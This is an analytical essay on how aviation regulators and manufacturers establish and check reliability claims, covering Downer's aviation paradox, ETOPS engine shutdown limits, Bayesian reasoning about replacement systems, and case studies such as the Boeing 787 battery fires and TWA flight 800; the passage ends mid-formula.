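In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the limits of tests and models should prevent engineers from reaching the near-perfect reliability that people demand of some technologies. Airliners nevertheless appear to have reached it, a contradiction he calls the aviation paradox. He summarizes the argument in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an essay written after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 near Portland, Oregon, in January 2024.

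To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to foresee whatever might happen to it in that time. An unusual climate might corrode a part, or an obscure combination of inputs might crash the software. Engineers rely on theories, tests and models, all of which simplify reality. For each tenfold improvement in reliability, they must foresee events ten times rarer, and sooner or later they will miss something important. Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents", because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken belief and because it is rational to expect such mistakes.

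Butler and Finelli had calculated how long the tests would have to last. Downer argues that even very long tests can leave out the conditions that matter. Earlier, in *When Failure is an Option* (2009), he criticised the way regulators treat redundancy, the duplication of equipment so that one failure does no harm. He argued that ambiguities in this approach lead to imperfect predictions of how much the duplicates help in practice.

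In his account, engineers get part of their confidence from tests and calculations and the rest from two habits. The first is investigating failures and close calls to find what the tests missed, which is expensive and requires companies to accept blame. The second is keeping the design stable. Manufacturers delayed or abandoned new materials and architectures even when these promised a commercial advantage. Stable designs make the investigations more useful, because the cause of a failure on one aircraft is worth knowing only if later aircraft are similar enough to share it.

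Downer doubts that regulators can enforce either habit. They can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but they cannot define that term precisely. Which parts count as safety-critical is also a matter of interpretation. The decisions therefore depend on managers who understand that meeting every written requirement is not enough.

He read the Portland accident as a sign that Boeing had fewer such managers. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. This was not a rational accident in Downer's sense, because engineers have long understood that bolts need to be in place. He cautioned against drawing large conclusions from small samples, and one missing set of bolts is weak evidence about how a company makes design decisions.

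### Weak points in the argument

Downer puts the average time between failures of an airliner's critical systems at more than a billion hours. That figure depends on how many critical systems an aircraft has. The world's airlines have about seven fatal accidents a year in roughly 75 to 100 million flight hours. If system failures still cause a tenth of them, as the British authority assumed for Concorde, all the systems on an aircraft together cause one fatal accident in about 110 to 140 million hours. The average for a single system exceeds a billion hours only if an aircraft has about ten or more critical systems. Aircraft probably have that many, but the paradox then depends partly on a count that regulators chose arbitrarily.

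New designs have also done better than the theory might lead one to expect. The Boeing 777 flew for 18 years before a passenger died in an accident. The Boeing 787, with its composite fuselage and unusually extensive electrical systems, flew for more than 13 years before its first fatal accident. Downer could reply that new aircraft inherit suppliers, test methods and lessons from earlier types, even when their materials are new. He could also point to the 787's batteries, a new technology that led the FAA to ground the type in 2013. These are fair replies, but if a composite aircraft counts as a continuation of aluminium ones, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory.

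Engineers can also object that caution about change sometimes preserves a problem. Boeing developed the 737 MAX from a 1960s airframe that sits low to the ground, so the MAX's larger engines had to be mounted further forward and higher. Boeing added the MCAS software to correct the resulting handling. A new aircraft might not have needed MCAS. Earlier 737s had flown for decades, but two MAXs crashed within the new version's first roughly 250 aircraft-years.

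No one has a comparison group for testing the explanation. Manufacturers were learning from failures at the same time as regulators were demanding better analysis, engines were improving, and airlines were training crews better and installing new warning systems. Rushby and colleagues offered another explanation for software, which is that careful development leaves many programs with no dangerous faults. Both explanations could be true, and no one can tell from accident totals how much each contributed. If outsiders cannot audit the habits Downer describes, regulators may not notice that a manufacturer has abandoned them until something fails.

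The explanation is still plausible, especially for the older jets. Whether it justifies trusting the next aircraft depends on how much of the existing record applies to a changed design.

### How regulators count another engine's record

According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think an engineer could reasonably find this too strict. A small change can make a system far less reliable, but this is rare. The old record should therefore count for a little less instead of nothing, though it is hard to determine how much less.

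Aviation regulators give partial credit for service experience with earlier engines or on other aircraft. Before ETOPS approval, EASA requires half as many engine-hours from a derivative engine as from a new one. The FAA may reduce the number of engine-hours it usually requires to account for experience on another aircraft, but a "significant portion" of the total must still come from the candidate aircraft. The rule doesn't specify a percentage. A manufacturer can also combine at least 15,000 engine-hours of service with most of the tests required for Early ETOPS.

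The smaller totals are not enough to show statistically that an engine meets its limit. The table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the shutdown rate for an engine that has had no shutdowns.

| Service required | Engine-hours | Upper bound, shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, combined method | 15,000 | 0.2 |
| EASA, derivative engine | 50,000 | 0.06 |
| EASA, new engine | 100,000 | 0.03 |
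| FAA, service method | 250,000 | 0.012 |

The limit for 180-minute diversions is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. Showing that an engine meets it at this level of confidence takes the FAA's full 250,000 hours of service with no more than one shutdown. With less service, the rest of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

Most of the confidence in a derivative engine comes from its parent's record. Suppose the parent has flown a million engine-hours with ten shutdowns, and the derivative has flown 50,000 with none. If the parent's hours count in full, the upper bound on the derivative's shutdown rate is about 0.016 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is within the limit. If they count for a tenth, giving 100,000 hours and one shutdown, the bound is 0.032. The parent's record has to count for nearly half before the derivative meets the limit. The right weight depends on what the engineers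 changed, so it can't be determined from either engine's service record.

Regulators are more willing to apply evidence of problems from one design to another than evidence of reliability. The FAA requires a manufacturer using the service method to consider relevant problems with similar equipment on other aircraft types, when that information is reasonably available. For Early ETOPS, this includes equipment on other manufacturers' aircraft. The difference makes sense because a fault in a similar pump shows that the fault is possible, whereas a million trouble-free hours on that pump may depend on a feature that the new one lacks.

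EASA also expects a type certificate holder to reassess ETOPS approval when the aircraft or engine changes, to establish whether any of the approval criteria apply. The company that made the change therefore does much of the assessment of its importance. This is a practical example of Downer's difficulty with "light modifications".

### The Boeing 777 and approval without a record

Early ETOPS is the hardest case, because the candidate aircraft has no service record at all. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 on 180-minute routes from its first day in service. In 1994 the FAA set special conditions for it, which are extra requirements for a particular design that the ordinary rules do not cover. They had five elements, all of which survive in the current rules:

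- Lessons learned. The manufacturer identifies problems on its earlier aircraft and shows what it has done to prevent them on the new one.
- Design for reliability. The manufacturer designs the propulsion system to prevent shutdowns. If it relies on analysis, the objective is to meet the usual shutdown-rate limit for the diversion time.
- Testing. The engine, the aircraft, any new technology and the maintenance procedures all go through tests that resemble long airline flights.
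- Demonstrated reliability. Failures during the flight tests must be similar in kind and frequency to those expected on aircraft that already have ETOPS approval.
- Problem tracking. The manufacturer reports each significant problem during development to the FAA and resolves it.

The engine test consists of 3,000 simulated flights, each a cycle from start to stop. Engineers unbalance the rotors so that the engine vibrates nearly as much as the maintenance limits allow. A new engine runs more smoothly than a worn one, so without the imbalance the test might miss cracks in pipes and brackets that appear only after years of service. Afterwards mechanics take the whole propulsion system apart and inspect it. If the aircraft depends on its auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, that unit must also complete 3,000 cycles.

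Such a test assumes that success under harsh conditions implies success under milder ones. Salako and colleagues express this by dividing use into types of demand. If type i makes up a share tᵢ of all demands and the system fails on a fraction qᵢ of the demands of that type, the overall failure probability is the sum of tᵢ × qᵢ. A test that contains more of the difficult types, without changing any qᵢ, will produce at least as many failures as ordinary service. Suppose an engine fails ten times as often when vibrating heavily, and vibrates heavily for 5% of its service. Its average failure rate in service is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45 times the rate in smooth running. An hour of constant heavy vibration then produces as many failures as about seven hours of service. The method works only if the test engineers have correctly identified what stresses the engine.

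For the 777, Boeing also flew about 1,000 demonstration flights with one aircraft. The current FAA rule specifies what such flights must include but not how many there must be. Crews must fly maximum-length diversions, some of them on one engine, and at least two of the one-engine diversions must use the same engine at maximum continuous thrust. The aircraft must also stand repeatedly in humid and bad weather before long flights at cruising altitude, and the manufacturer must maintain it using the procedures it recommends to airlines.

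If the 777's 1,000 flights averaged three hours, they gave 6,000 engine-hours. An engine exactly at the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would average 0.12 shutdowns in that time. An engine ten times worse would average 1.2, but would still have a 30% chance of having none. Flight tests on this scale can expose a bad engine, but they are too short to measure a good engine's shutdown rate.

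Regulators therefore watch an early approval closely. Under EASA's guidance, a serious event or a series of related events can lead to immediate revocation. For an isolated problem, the manufacturer has 30 days to produce a plan that EASA approves. The manufacturer depends on airlines to report such events, and a new type may have only a few operators. EASA can also grant a shorter diversion time than the manufacturer wanted if the manufacturer departs from the agreed programme of tests and analysis.

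United Airlines began flying the 777 in June 1995, with Pratt & Whitney engines and approval to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. Engine shutdown counts from the first year would have been too small to show much about whether the engines met the shutdown rate limit. Twenty aircraft flying 3,500 hours each would accumulate 140,000 engine-hours. At the limit, they would have about three shutdowns on average, and any number from zero to six would be unremarkable.

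Later approvals are better evidence of the 777's reliability. In December 2011 the FAA approved 777s with General Electric engines for diversions of up to 330 minutes. Because the limit on in-flight shutdowns is stricter beyond 180 minutes, these engines had probably reached half the shutdown rate that Early ETOPS aims for at 180 minutes, though only after more than a decade of corrections.

The early tests could miss problems that later appeared in service. In 1997 British Airways temporarily withdrew its General Electric-powered 777s from transatlantic routes because gearbox bearings were wearing out. The 2008 fuel-icing accident at Heathrow happened more than 12 years after the type entered service. Neither problem shows that Early ETOPS was a mistake. An approval based on a service record could also have missed the fuel icing, which no one had identified in years of flying.

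### The Trent 1000 on the Boeing 787

The Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, one of two engines available on the 787, lost part of its approval after years in service. In April 2018 the FAA cut the longest diversion allowed for 787s with the Package C version of the engine from 330 minutes to 140. Airlines had about 380 of these engines.

The problem was in the intermediate-pressure compressor. At high thrust, and at certain temperatures and altitudes, airflow made some of its blades vibrate at their natural frequency. The vibration gradually cracked them, and a broken blade could shut down the engine. When one engine stops in cruise, the crew increases thrust on the other, possibly for hours. A diversion would therefore have put the remaining engine in the conditions that damaged its blades, and that engine might already have had cracks.

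The shutdown rate is a poor guide to this danger because engines in normal cruise spend little time at such high thrust. In EASA's formula for losing both engines, the danger affects the failure rate of the remaining engine, the term with the least support from the fleet record. The FAA acted because engineers had worked out how the blades were failing.

If failure rates are constant, as is usual with the formula, shortening the diversion from 330 minutes to 140 on a 15-hour flight reduces the chance of losing both engines by a little over 40%. The real benefit was probably larger, because fatigue damage accumulates and the last hours of the longer diversion would have been much more dangerous than the first.

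Rolls-Royce redesigned the blades, and 787s with the new blades could again fly routes with longer diversion times. Airlines had to ground aircraft while they waited for repairs and spare engines.

The Trent 1000 case complicates any simple rule about derivatives. Earlier versions of the engine had been in service since 2011, so their record would have looked relevant to Package C. In June 2018 Rolls-Royce reported the same kind of problem in a small number of the earlier Package B engines that had flown many hours. The fault was therefore not confined to the newer version, and it appeared only after long use. This supports Downer's view that engineers learn things from service that they do not learn from tests. It also shows that a record can look reassuring simply because the engines are still young.

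### What a belief in improvement is worth

Manufacturers usually replace a system with one they think is better, so it seems reasonable to assume the new system is at least as reliable as the old. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor can claim from this belief. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favourable prior that fits a few stated beliefs.

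Their measure is the probability that a system fails when called upon, such as an emergency system that has to shut down a reactor. The assessor is confident to degree c that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p. If the belief in improvement is right, the new system's failure probability is at worst p. If it is wrong, nothing rules out a system that always fails, so the worst case is 1. The highest expected failure probability is therefore

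c × p + (1 − c) × 1

With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 90%, this is 0.1009, about a hundred times the old system's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt that the new system is no worse than the old one. Even if c were 100%, the figure would fall only to p, because "no worse" allows the new system to be exactly as good as the old one.

In practice the assessor is also unsure about the old system. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is no more than 1 in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case failure probability is 0.11. Ten successful demands cut it to 0.005, because they make it very unlikely that the system almost always fails. The next table uses arbitrary examples from Littlewood and colleagues to show the effect of further successes.

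| Belief that the old system has no faults | Worst case after 1,000 successes | Worst case after 10,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 50% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first row, no amount of testing reduces the figure below 1 in 1,000, because in the worst case the old system was exactly that reliable and the new one is no better. The other rows avoid this floor because the assessor thinks the old system may be perfect. Someone who is 50% sure that the old system is perfect, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, must give at least a 40% chance to both being perfect. Successful demands make that possibility more likely. If the assessor's belief that the old system is perfect were no stronger than their doubt that the new one is at least as good, this minimum would fall to zero and the benefit would disappear.

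Littlewood and colleagues showed that it is optimistic to treat a new system as merely equal to the old one, as a cautious assessor might, and use everything known about the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new. This holds even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability averages 1 in 1,000 and the new system then handles 100,000 demands without failing. The old system's prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high.

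Knowing that the new system is no worse than the old one limits how bad it can be but does not establish how much better it is. The new system may be only as good as an excellent old one, or somewhat better than a poor one but still poor, at a level that is hard to rule out by testing. Successful demands therefore raise confidence in the new system more slowly than the shortcut implies.

When an assessor has only weak confidence that a new system improves on an old one, relying on the old system's record can require more testing than ignoring it. In another example, an assessor with 90% confidence in the improvement needs 100,000 successful demands to reach a worst-case expected failure probability of 1.14 × 10⁻⁴. An assessor who ignores the old system can claim the same figure with 99% confidence after 40,394 successful demands. The two claims are not quite the same, since the first is an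 average and the second an upper bound.

The value of c has to come from experience with similar changes. For a correction to existing software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% is conservative, since programmers usually improve the software when they fix a fault. Salako and colleagues would base the doubt on how often comparable fixes have made systems less reliable. They also warn that a better development process can still produce an unusually poor system. Regulators could collect such figures for derivative engines, but their published hour requirements do not include an explicit value for c.

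The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused the inertial guidance equipment of Ariane 4, which had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, which made a number too large for the software to handle, and the rocket was lost less than a minute after lift-off. New routes or climates can have a similar effect on an unchanged airliner.

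A mistaken belief in improvement matters more the longer the fleet record takes to correct it. If an assessor is 90% sure that a derivative engine's shutdown rate is 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, like its parent's, and gives the remaining 10% to a rate of 0.05, then 100,000 engine-hours without a shutdown raise that confidence to 99.8%. If the assessor is instead 90% sure that a redesigned control system fails catastrophically once in a billion flight hours, and gives the remaining 10% to five times that rate, then 100 million flight hours without such a failure raise that confidence only to 93%. A successful type takes about 30 years to fly that many hours.

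## Did certified systems meet their predicted failure rates?

Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion in advance, and Downer argued that airliners became safe largely through stable designs and learning from failures. Neither argument shows whether manufacturers' predictions were right. Only a few comparisons of predicted and actual failure rates are public, and most were made because something failed.

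A prediction can give the wrong rate for a failure mode (a particular way in which something fails), omit a failure mode, or miss its effects on the rest of the aircraft. Engineers can use flight hours and event counts to correct a wrong rate, but an omitted failure mode has no predicted rate to compare with those data.

| System | Prediction or limit | Events and hours in service | Main reason for the result |
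|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 battery, cell releasing gas or smoke | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 2 in under 52,000 flight hours, 3 in under 250,000 | Rate borrowed from cells in industrial use |
| Boeing 787 battery, fire | 1 in a billion flight hours, for overcharging only | 1 in under 52,000 flight hours | Spread of a short circuit between cells left out |
| Boeing 747 fuel tank | No fault tree required at certification | At least 2 explosions, in 1976 and on TWA flight 800 in 1996 | Designers relied on removing every source of ignition |
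| MD-80 tail jackscrew | Loss of all threads not considered | 1 crash, Alaska Airlines flight 261 | Wear left out of the safety analysis |
| Airbus A330 air-data unit | Effect of repeated false readings not fully considered | 3 faults in 128 million unit-hours, 1 sudden dive | Flight computers could act on the false readings |
| Engines on ETOPS twins | At most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 180 minutes | 0.01 or lower by 2007 | Better designs and maintenance |
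| All airliners | 1 severe accident in 10 million flight hours from systems | 1 fatal accident in 11 to 14 million flight hours from all causes | Several causes, which accident totals cannot separate |

### Two battery failures in 52,000 hours

The 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. The main battery supplies backup electrical power, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit in the tail. The Japanese company GS Yuasa made both for Thales, which designed that part of the electrical system for Boeing.

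On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw flames at the connector of the auxiliary power unit's battery. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed through 32,000 feet. The pilots smelled burning and landed at Takamatsu, Japan, where four people suffered minor injuries while evacuating on the slides. The FAA grounded US airlines' 787s that day, and other regulators did the same.

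In both cases a cell overheated and vented, meaning its safety disc opened and released gas and liquid. Boeing had predicted about one such event in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). The whole 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

If the prediction was right, the expected number of events in that time was 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0052. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of two or more is approximately

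0.0052² ÷ 2 = 0.0000135, or about 1 in 74,000.

Bad luck is a poor explanation, even though an aircraft has many systems and people notice the ones that fail. If the 787 had 1,000 different failure conditions, each correctly predicted to occur once in 10 million hours, the chance that at least one would occur twice so early would be only about 1 in 74.

The observed rate was almost 400 times the predicted one. A rate based on two events is very uncertain, but even the low end of the 95% range is nearly 50 times the prediction. In January 2014 a third battery vented on a 787 parked at Narita, near Tokyo. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) counted these three events in less than 250,000 flight hours, about 120 times the predicted rate.

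Boeing changed the battery between the second and third events, so the three events did not all involve the same design. Airlines added insulation between the cells and a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. In the third event, at Narita, one cell vented, the other seven still produced normal voltage, and the enclosure kept the electrolyte out of the cabin. If the original prediction had applied to the modified battery, the chance of any event in those roughly 200,000 hours would have been about 2%. The modification evidently limited the damage, but it is harder to tell from one event whether it also made cells fail less often.

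### How GS Yuasa calculated the rate

GS Yuasa estimated the failure rate of the 787's battery cells before any had flown. It used records of about 14,000 industrial cells with a similar structure, none of which was known to have failed. It applied the Poisson distribution to those cells' operating hours at a 60% confidence level, then adjusted the result for cell size. Boeing adopted the estimate.

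With no failures in T hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.92/T at 60% confidence and 3/T at 95%. An aircraft has 16 of these cells, so one event in 10 million flight hours corresponds to a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each cell. Ignoring the size adjustment, GS Yuasa would have needed about 150 million cell-hours without a failure to support that rate at 60% confidence, or a little over a year's use of each industrial cell. That is a substantial amount of data if the cells on the aircraft behave like the ones on the ground.

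The Japanese investigators objected to the confidence level and said that 90% or 95% would have been appropriate. They thought the level used might have come from a Japanese industrial standard for electronic parts made continuously to substantially the same design. Using 95% would have raised the estimate about 3.3 times, putting it above the requirement of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and Boeing would have had to find more evidence or change the design. The choice of confidence level still accounts for very little of the 400-fold error.

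Most of the error must have come from treating the two kinds of cell as equivalent. Their active materials were not identical, but GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depended more on its mechanical design and manufacture than on its chemistry, which it expected to affect only the consequences of a failure. The NTSB accepted that engineers commonly borrow failure rates in this way for parts made under controlled processes and used under similar stress. But it found no documented comparison of the two uses, although an aircraft battery goes through changes of altitude, for example, that a battery on the ground does not. The count of zero also included only failures that customers had reported to GS Yuasa.

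The investigators never determined what caused the short circuits inside the cells. NTSB staff who visited the factory saw wrinkles in the cell windings and debris from welding, which the inspections could not reliably detect. All three events happened in January, and the Japanese board thought that charging cold cells might have contributed. If so, the failure rate was higher in cold weather, and even a correct average would have understated the winter rate.

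### A fire that was missing from the fault tree

Several newspapers and websites reported a much lower predicted rate. Quartz's *The one-in-a-billion risk of battery fire that happened twice in 52,000* compared both events with a rate of one per billion flight hours. That figure came from Boeing's certification work but applied to something else.

Boeing had classed a battery venting smoke with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and venting or smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. Its analysis found that only overcharging could cause a battery fire, so it required that overcharging be extremely improbable. The prediction for venting was therefore one in 10 million flight hours. The two events should be compared with that figure, and only the Boston event involved a fire.

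A short circuit inside one cell of the Boston battery made that cell overheat, and the heat spread until all eight cells had failed. The battery had not been overcharged, so the fire was not evidence against Boeing's figure for the probability of overcharging. Boeing's assessment had no figure for a fire that started this way, because Boeing assumed that a short circuit would make only one cell vent. The Japanese board found that Thales's fault tree did not cover the spread of overheating between cells.

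The assumption rested mainly on a test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a charged battery to cause a short circuit. That cell released smoke, but the others did not vent. Boeing concluded that certification did not need to include the internal short-circuit test, and the FAA agreed.

The single nail test in 2006 could not have shown how results varied with test conditions, and its conditions differed from those on the aircraft. GS Yuasa used an early version of the battery, did not heat it to its maximum operating temperature of 70°C, and did not connect the ground wire that joins the battery case to the airframe. After the two failures, Japanese investigators repeated the nail test three times. Overheating spread in both tests with the ground wire, one at 70°C and one at 30°C, but not in the test without it at 30°C. In a separate American test at 70°C,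 overheating spread to every cell even without a ground wire.

With the wire connected, a swollen cell could touch the metal bar beside it and send around 1,000 amps through the battery case. The resulting arcs heated the neighbouring cells. The Japanese tests also showed that a venting cell could make the battery disconnect itself, which the designers had not expected. That would be dangerous if the battery were the aircraft's only remaining power source.

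Boeing even took the 70°C temperature limit from the older nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. Later tests showed that the new cells began to heat themselves at 62°C.

Boeing's assessment assumed, without saying so, that overheating would stay in one cell, so reviewers at Boeing and the FAA had little reason to question the assumption. One of the FAA's nine special conditions for the battery required a design that ruled out self-sustaining increases in temperature, but the certification documents did not connect that requirement to the assumption or to a test of it.

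In 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing team concluded that the 787 was "soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level". That conclusion is defensible for the aircraft as a whole, which had caused no deaths and by then had a modified battery. But the battery had failed far more often than predicted.

### Fuel tanks and TWA flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited. The most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring.

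The FAA certified the 747 in 1969 without requiring a fault tree. The NTSB asked Boeing to produce one after the accident, and later asked NASA to review it. Both the NTSB and NASA thought that some of its failure rates and exposure times (how long a fault might stay hidden) were too low. Because these errors multiply, an analyst who understates the rates of two failures threefold each, and the exposure time for one of the failures tenfold, will calculate a combined rate that is 90 times too low.

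The NTSB could not find a single reliable source of component failure data to correct the figures. Manufacturers' records and the FAA's service difficulty reports were both incomplete. The NTSB worried that manufacturers had used similarly questionable data in fault trees that the FAA had accepted for other aircraft. It concluded in *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) that such analyses should not be the only evidence that a fuel system is unlikely to fail catastrophically.

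TWA 800 is better evidence of ignition sources that safety analyses miss than of how predicted and observed rates compare, because Boeing made its calculation after the explosion. Manufacturers had assumed that fuel vapour could always burn and had tried to remove everything that might ignite it. The NTSB thought this approach fundamentally flawed, because experience had shown that engineers could not foresee and reliably eliminate every ignition source. Fuel tanks had also exploded on an Iranian Air Force 747 in 1976 and a Boeing 737 in 1990, and another 737's tank exploded in 2001.

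In its slides on the accident, the NTSB called for independent means of surviving a failure "regardless of the calculated probability". An advisory committee estimated in 1998 that filling fuel tanks with inert gas would cost more than $20 billion. The FAA's 2001 rule required new designs either to limit flammable vapour or to withstand its ignition. In 2002 the FAA presented a prototype inert-gas system for existing aircraft. Like the steel box around the 787's battery, these measures make an aircraft's safety depend less on whether the predicted failure rate is correct.

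Two other accidents in the NTSB's 2006 review involved failures that certification had missed. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, engineers found several ways its rudder control could fail that the original analysis may not have identified.

In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed off California, killing 88 people, after the threads wore away in a nut that held the tailplane in position. The designers had checked that the jackscrew, the long screw on which this nut moved, could carry its loads with 90% of the threads gone, but had not considered losing all of them. They had left wear out of the safety analysis because nobody could determine a failure rate for it.

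The MD-80's jackscrew needed regular greasing. The manufacturer originally recommended lubricating it every 300 to 350 flight hours, but Alaska Airlines had extended the interval to about 2,500 hours by 1996. Even an accurate failure rate for a well-greased nut would not have applied to the accident aircraft. As with the 787's battery, the analysis left out a condition of use.

### Qantas flight 72 and faults in software

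On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia suddenly pitched nose-down. Passengers not wearing seat belts were much more likely to be injured, and their injuries were more severe. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* traced the dive to two separate problems.

The first was in one of the three air-data units, which measure speed, altitude and the angle at which the air meets the wing. The unit sent repeated false spikes in this angle without marking them as invalid. ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure* describes three occurrences of this fault on this model of unit, all on A330s.

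The other problem was in the flight computers' software, which in a very specific situation could respond to spikes from just one unit by pushing the nose down (ATSB, 2011). Airbus had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes when it developed the software in the early 1990s. It redesigned the calculation after the accident.

The air-data units had operated for a combined 128 million hours, according to FlightGlobal. Three faults in that time give a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per unit-hour. An A330 has three units, so it would have such a fault about once in 14 million flight hours, which is rarer than the limit of one in 10 million for hazardous failures.

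The observed rate of the dive itself is within the limit for a hazardous condition but roughly 20 times the limit for a catastrophic one. If all the aircraft with these units had three of them, they flew about 43 million hours and had one such dive. The 95% upper confidence bound is 4.7 ÷ 43 million, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, barely above the hazardous limit. The safety of the design therefore depends on how severe such a dive could be, and the number of events does not measure that severity.

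Two of the three faults happened in the same unit, the one on the Qantas aircraft. If 3,000 equally reliable units had flown the 128 million hours, the chance of two of the three faults occurring in the same unit would have been about 1 in 1,000. The ATSB thought a rare trigger had probably combined with a slight weakness in certain units, but it never established the exact origin. If some units were weaker, the average failure rate was too low for them and too high for the rest, and an airline could not tell which kind it had until one failed.

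Certification does not assign software a failure rate, so faults like the one in the flight computers cannot be compared with a prediction. In 1996 the reliability engineer Martin Shooman used airworthiness directives to try to estimate how often avionics software had problems. These directives are public, so anyone can repeat the count without waiting for manufacturers to release their own data.

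The result is difficult to compare with 10⁻⁹, however. A directive records a regulator's decision to act, and one directive may follow a single failure, several failures or a fault found in testing. The 2025 directive on the A320's flight computers, for example, followed one reported upset. Many faults never lead to a directive because they are harmless or because the manufacturer corrects them voluntarily. A count of directives can therefore understate the number of software faults, and it does not measure how often software causes a catastrophe.

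### The accident record against the original target

Regulators in the 1960s allowed aircraft systems to cause, in total, one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. If systems still cause about a tenth of fatal accidents, they now cause one fatal accident per 110 to 140 million hours, a rate more than ten times lower.

This limits how many predictions can be badly wrong. At one system-caused accident in 125 million hours, an average airliner could have at most about eight catastrophic failure conditions occurring at the 10⁻⁹ limit, or one occurring at eight times that limit and no others. The estimate that systems cause a tenth of fatal accidents is old, but even if they caused a third, the total would still be well inside the target.

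A bad aircraft type can still have little visible effect on the average. Suppose a type flies 1% of the world's airline hours, or about 900,000 a year, and its systems cause one fatal accident per million hours, ten times the allowance for all systems together. It would add about one accident a year to a world total of about seven, an increase smaller than the normal variation from year to year. The two 737 MAX crashes, for example, did not undo the long-term improvement in the world rate.

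The accident totals also include the effect of corrections. If the FAA had left the 787's battery unchanged, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about 16 battery failures a year, even at the low end of the 95% range for the failure rate. Engineers prevented those failures by modifying the battery after discovering that the prediction was wrong. Data from later flights are therefore useful for evaluating the modified battery but provide little evidence about the original assessment.

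Engine shutdown rates are the best-documented success, because airlines reported enough shutdowns for regulators to see the rate fall to half the limit for 180-minute flights. However, this compares the rate with a limit that manufacturers had a strong incentive to meet, not with a prediction. A good early rate also does not rule out faults that develop with age, as the Trent 1000's blade cracks showed.

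### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety assessments. Investigators publish parts of them after an accident or serious incident, usually because the assessment was wrong. They don't write similar reports about pumps that fail as often as expected, so the public cases show how predictions go wrong but can't be used to estimate what proportion do.

Suppose an assessment predicts that each of 1,000 failure conditions will occur once in 10 million hours, and that 990 of these predictions are right but ten are too low by a factor of 100. During the first 52,000 hours, about one of those ten conditions would occur twice, while the chance of that happening to at least one of the other 990 is about 1 in 75. The public would probably hear about one prediction that was wrong by a factor of 100, even though 99% of the assessment's predictions were correct.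 A much worse assessment could also produce only one published case if investigators looked at only the most serious failure.

There appears to be no published study that systematically compares predicted and observed rates across the systems of a certified airliner. The nearest attempt for the 787 is an analysis of its reliability by Pandian, Pecht and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven reliability analysis of Boeing 787 Dreamliner*. They collected failures from official reports and aviation websites and fitted a model in which the expected number of failures after T flight hours is

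N(T) = kT^β

The failure rate is constant if β is 1 and falls if β is below 1. They estimated β at 0.7 for the period after the 787 returned to service, which implies that the failure rate fell by about 19% each time total flying doubled. By the end of the period, the modelled rate was about one reported failure per 70,000 flight hours. They also recorded that Boeing had conceded that the 787's reliability was below the company's expectations and below that of the earlier 777.

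This is plausible evidence of improvement, but the data are rough. Pandian and colleagues had no published flight hours for the fleet, so they assumed that every delivered aircraft flew half the time. They estimated 115,000 to 160,000 hours for the first quarter of 2013, but the NTSB gave less than 52,000 when the fleet was grounded that January, so their estimate was two to three times too high. Press coverage of the 787 also probably changed over time, which would affect how many failures outsiders could count. Pandian and colleagues found no public data on parts that airlines had removed and replaced, and argued that airlines and the FAA should publish such data.

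### Data that could answer the question

A useful comparison would start with the assessment the manufacturer completed before the type entered service, taking from it each failure condition's predicted rate, the component failure rates behind that prediction, and the assumptions about use and maintenance. Figures revised after a failure would be unsuitable, because an engineer who knows the result can adjust the calculation to fit it.

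Airlines would then need to supply the hours for each component and the number of failures, including components with none. They already track unscheduled removals, which are parts taken off outside planned maintenance. The usual measure is

flight hours × units per aircraft ÷ unscheduled removals

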